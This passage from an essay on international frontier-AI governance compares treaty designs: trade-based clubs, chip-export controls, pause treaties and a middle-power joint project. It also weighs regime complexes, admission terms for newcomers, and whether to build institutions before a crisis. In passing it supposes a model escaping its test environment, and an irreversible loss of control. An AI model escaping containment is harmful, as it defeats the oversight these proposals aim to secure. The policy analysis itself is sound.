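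The same condition can bring the arrangement down. If three members leave, each remaining member still has trade worth 6 inside and could get only 5 outside. If a fourth leaves, trade is worth 5 inside and 6 outside, so the rest do better by leaving too. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a key state could set off such a cascade, and that a small number of large markets might be enough. They also expect this stricter version to take more political will to found than one in which each state chooses whether to impose the bans.

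Another reason they give for starting small is that a ready-made small agreement gives its founders a fallback if wider talks fail, so a state cannot stop everything by refusing to sign. But they accept that a group of like-minded countries setting its own standards would have less legitimacy elsewhere, and that other countries would comply less. They want representatives of states with and without frontier developers to manage the founding talks together, with input from all UN members. Large groups can sometimes negotiate quickly too. In 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that founded the UN's aviation agency.

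### Access to chips

Belfield's September 2024 plan starts from the chip-export controls that the United States and its allies already had. He proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, which would set safeguards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. He also proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar members from selling large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.

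The agency would grow out of the network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits in five phases:

1. The institutes test the next generation of frontier models.
2. They build secure ways to share data and agree on the best methods.
3. Governments turn those methods into common safeguards at the summits.
4. The agency checks whether companies and states keep to them, at first by comparing published documents.
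5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres.

Meanwhile the chip-producing states would register every advanced chip, trace who holds it, and build in features that reveal its location. Belfield thought that reports from only six companies would be enough to start the register. The agreement needs only a few governments to take an active part, because the companies that make the chips and the machines used to produce them are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. An excluded country could buy chips again once it complied. Stockpiling would not help it much, since new generations of chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

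Belfield thought the agency would more likely begin with US allies and without China, partly because China objects to the export controls and the allies fear espionage. He conceded that his plan might antagonise China and encourage smuggling, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the conditions. But he argued that existing controls already exclude some buyers completely, while his agreement would give them a way back in.

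The third phase of Belfield's plan relied on the summits to agree on risk thresholds, as ministers had planned in Seoul, but the Paris summit dropped that work five months after he published. The plan depends on every stage, yet it assigned the hardest political step to a forum whose host could change the agenda. Chip-producing states could still begin chip registration, because that step did not depend on the summits.

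### Power to stop development

Two other proposals focus on stopping dangerous work. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier treaty proposals and outlined a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Developers above a computing threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

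In their review, the thresholds at which controls would begin ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The proposed network would also have to rely on tests that the British institute has said cannot certify a system as safe. The proposed network would be much more powerful than the existing network of institutes. Chatham House noted in June 2026 that governments had not designed the existing network for political action, although it thought middle powers could use it to coordinate.

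The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would hold the first seats on its Executive Council. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

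The ban would start at about a hundredth of the computing power that Chinese and South Korean rules use to define a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause would probably gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. The two founders would therefore need everyone else to join, and the draft offers newcomers security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions as a last resort. The council could admit other states with significant power or special influence over AI development, but it would stay small so that it could change its rules quickly.

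The proposal resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its founders and benefits, but here the founders would make the main sacrifice themselves. That should make the bargain easier for other states to accept, but it also makes it much harder to begin. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist.

### A joint project of middle powers

A group can also start small by building AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes that middle powers pool their computing power, researchers and data to develop frontier models. It argues that a country that relies on American or Chinese models can lose access to them, and that a country that avoids them may fall behind. Seven months after the paper was published, an American order led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide,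 which supports the first point.

The blueprint says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But it also projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster for it will cost about $20 billion. Countries could take part at different levels, from founding member to research partner. The founders would decide who may use the models and on what terms.

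The members would commit to responsible development, but the project would still add another frontier developer. It would reduce risk only if it drew researchers away from less careful companies or gave its members influence over other developers' rules. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Anton Leicht saw promise in a joint project but thought it probably would not happen.

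The table compares the trade-based plans, the US–China agreement and the joint project.

| Plan | Likely founders | What brings others in | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A few states that already regulate advanced AI | Trade with members; help with monitoring | Bans on goods made with their AI, and possibly on chip sales to them |
| Belfield | Chip-producing US allies, probably without China | Advanced chips; shared benefits of AI | No large chip purchases until they comply |
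| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Security; AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Sanctions if necessary |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Middle powers with computing power and researchers | Guaranteed access to joint models | No penalty |

### Dividing the work among forums

Another way to avoid choosing between small clubs and universal forums is to give each task to a group of the right size. In their 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Klein and Patrick applied the idea of a regime complex to AI. The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor had developed the idea for climate change. Klein and Patrick define a regime complex as a "collage of overlapping multilateral arrangements", in which no institution has authority over the others. In climate policy, a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds, groups of large economies and coalitions of cities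 all work at the same time.

Klein and Patrick named four tasks for AI governance: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security. They argued that some of this work needs every country, while other parts may be possible only among a few that share aims or have the necessary capabilities. For frontier AI, science and capacity-building suit universal bodies, because a scientific panel gains credibility from broad membership and doesn't commit anyone to act. Binding limits suit a small group, because only a few states have developers who could exceed them.

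*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already divided similar tasks among four possible institutions: an expert commission, a standards body, a partnership to widen access to AI and a joint safety research project. It left open how to persuade states to join the standards body. A regime complex lets the other three start while that problem remains unsolved.

Klein and Patrick acknowledge that, without a coordinator, institutions may duplicate one another's work and leave gaps. Military AI is already one such gap, because the Geneva Dialogue and the Paris summit statement left it out, and Trager and colleagues would leave it to separate agreements.

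Incident reporting has the opposite problem. The Frontier Model Forum, the signatories of the two autumn coalitions and the US–China dialogue have each promised some way of sharing warnings. A company whose model escaped its test environment might have to send each of them a different report, and nobody could require them to use the same definition of an incident.

Governments can also choose the forum that suits them and neglect the others, or create a rival one. Klein and Patrick expected this especially between the United States and China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Chinese-led body, criticises growing fragmentation and recommends a system centred on the UN. It also lists China's own proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which would add another forum. The supporters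 of a small start and those of a universal system overlap somewhat, since Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the programme behind the World Internet Conference report and co-wrote the Trager proposal.

Klein and Patrick's remedy was for countries to agree early on shared principles and to include rivals on some subjects, as Britain did when it invited China to Bletchley. They cited cyberspace as a warning, since discord among the major powers had badly fragmented its governance. Shared principles help different bodies avoid contradicting one another, but someone still has to notice dangers that none of them is addressing. The UN's scientific panel could do this, without any power over the other bodies, by reporting each year which risks no forum covers.

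### Terms for newcomers

A small club that plans to expand has to decide what newcomers must accept. If they can bargain over the rules, each one may weaken them a little, and the club ends up with the diluted rules its founders wanted to avoid. The usual solution is to set a short list of core duties and admit only states that accept all of them. For frontier AI, the list might be independent testing of whether models can help make biological weapons, a proven way to shut a model down, reports of serious incidents, and access for inspectors.

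Founders can be flexible about time and money instead. A country without a frontier developer could take several extra years to set up its regulator with little loss of safety, and richer members could pay for the staff. A country with a leading developer should not get the same delay, since its companies are the ones the rules are meant to restrain.

Admission rules do not protect the core once newcomers can vote. Suppose that nine founders allow a two-thirds majority to loosen the rules. They can block any change until the club has 27 members, when the other 18 can outvote them. The club could guard against this by requiring a majority of the founders, as well as a majority of all members, to loosen a duty. Newcomers would probably resent this permanent privilege. The IAEA has a more flexible version, which reserves board seats for whichever ten states are most advanced in nuclear technology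 at the time. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, so that influence would shift as other countries' industries grew.

Safeguards against weakening the rules can also stop members from updating them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that tested a device before 1 January 1967, so India, which held its first test in 1974, could not join as a nuclear-weapon state. Amending the treaty requires the consent of all five recognised nuclear powers, among others, and the parties have never amended it.

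AI rules would become outdated much sooner. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. If better algorithms accounted for all of that, a model that needed 10²⁴ operations in 2023 would need only about 10²² in 2027, and a treaty with a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to revise thresholds every year or every couple of months. Founders could put the duties in the treaty and the thresholds in an annex, which a technical committee could tighten by majority vote. Governments would then be accepting future rules they had not seen, so they would want the right to object and to leave.

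Newcomers would still be accepting rules they had not written. The states without nuclear weapons won changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it opened for signature, when the sponsors still needed their support. Founders of an AI agreement could publish a draft and respond to comments from states they had not invited before settling the core duties. This would delay the agreement by a few months, but the founders might learn, for example, that a testing rule assumes laboratories that most countries don't have.

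A club can require new members to accept its text in full only if they need the club more than it needs them. Kenya or Norway might accept a finished text in return for testing help and a vote. China would not, and nor would the United States if others had written the text. If the founders offered either of them easier terms, other members would want the same. Any state whose restraint is essential to the agreement should therefore help write it. The main weakness of Belfield's order of joining is that China comes too late to do so, while the main strength of the order that Scher and colleagues propose is that it gives such states this role. Willing middle powers could still prepare a draft and test its methods, if they were ready to let the United States and China change it.

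### Whether to build before a crisis

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 31 months to go from joint draft to entry into force, even with superpower backing throughout. At the rate the UN scientific panel estimates, the software tasks that AI agents can handle would become roughly 20 to 200 times larger in that time. A treaty that expanded in stages over a decade, as the nuclear system did, would end up regulating a different technology from the one it was written for.

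Leicht, who writes about AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a broader case against building institutions in advance in his spring 2025 essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He argues that the United States wants little from other countries on AI regulation, and that middle powers have neither the leverage nor the expertise to impose it. Verification would also require both leading powers to reveal closely guarded information. In his view, better institutional design cannot make up for these missing incentives.

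He adds that governments disagree about how much AI matters and keep changing their minds. The European Union's AI Act began as technical legislation on consumer markets. Once AI became a prominent political issue, heads of government reopened compromises that officials had reached, and the law almost failed. An international agreement that took years to negotiate could be put at risk this way several times.

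Leicht expects agreements to follow shocks, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did. Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race, and the United States had little need for more warships. He also cites the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, though it did not last. He recommends that governments keep short, separable proposals "in the drawer" for a late-night crisis meeting, and that officials from likely mediating countries, such as Switzerland, Germany, Qatar and India, learn about AI beforehand.

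The events of 2026 partly support his view. The Call for Control, the Paris Call and the US–China incident channel all came after the summer's break-ins, and none of them created an institution. But it was easier to react where an institution already existed. The UN's scientific panel could analyse the Hugging Face breach so quickly because the General Assembly had created it a year earlier. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), ThinkTankWeekly's summary of a Chatham House report, draws a similar lesson from the 2008 financial crisis and the WannaCry cyberattack. It argues that a crisis may be the only trigger for binding cooperation, but that existing institutions and expertise affect how well governments use the crisis.

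The history of the Financial Action Task Force supports that view. The task force dealt only with money laundering until the attacks of 11 September 2001. By the end of October, its members had agreed on eight recommendations against the financing of terrorism, which they could apply through their existing assessments and lists. An AI standards body with a handful of members, a tested method of inspection and a one-page list of core duties could respond to a shock in the same way.

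Governments would still be in charge and able to negotiate after most of the crises Leicht lists, such as pathogens, cyberattacks and an expensive arms race. Waiting for a crisis does not work if the crisis is an irreversible loss of control, so any limit meant to prevent that would have to be in force beforehand.
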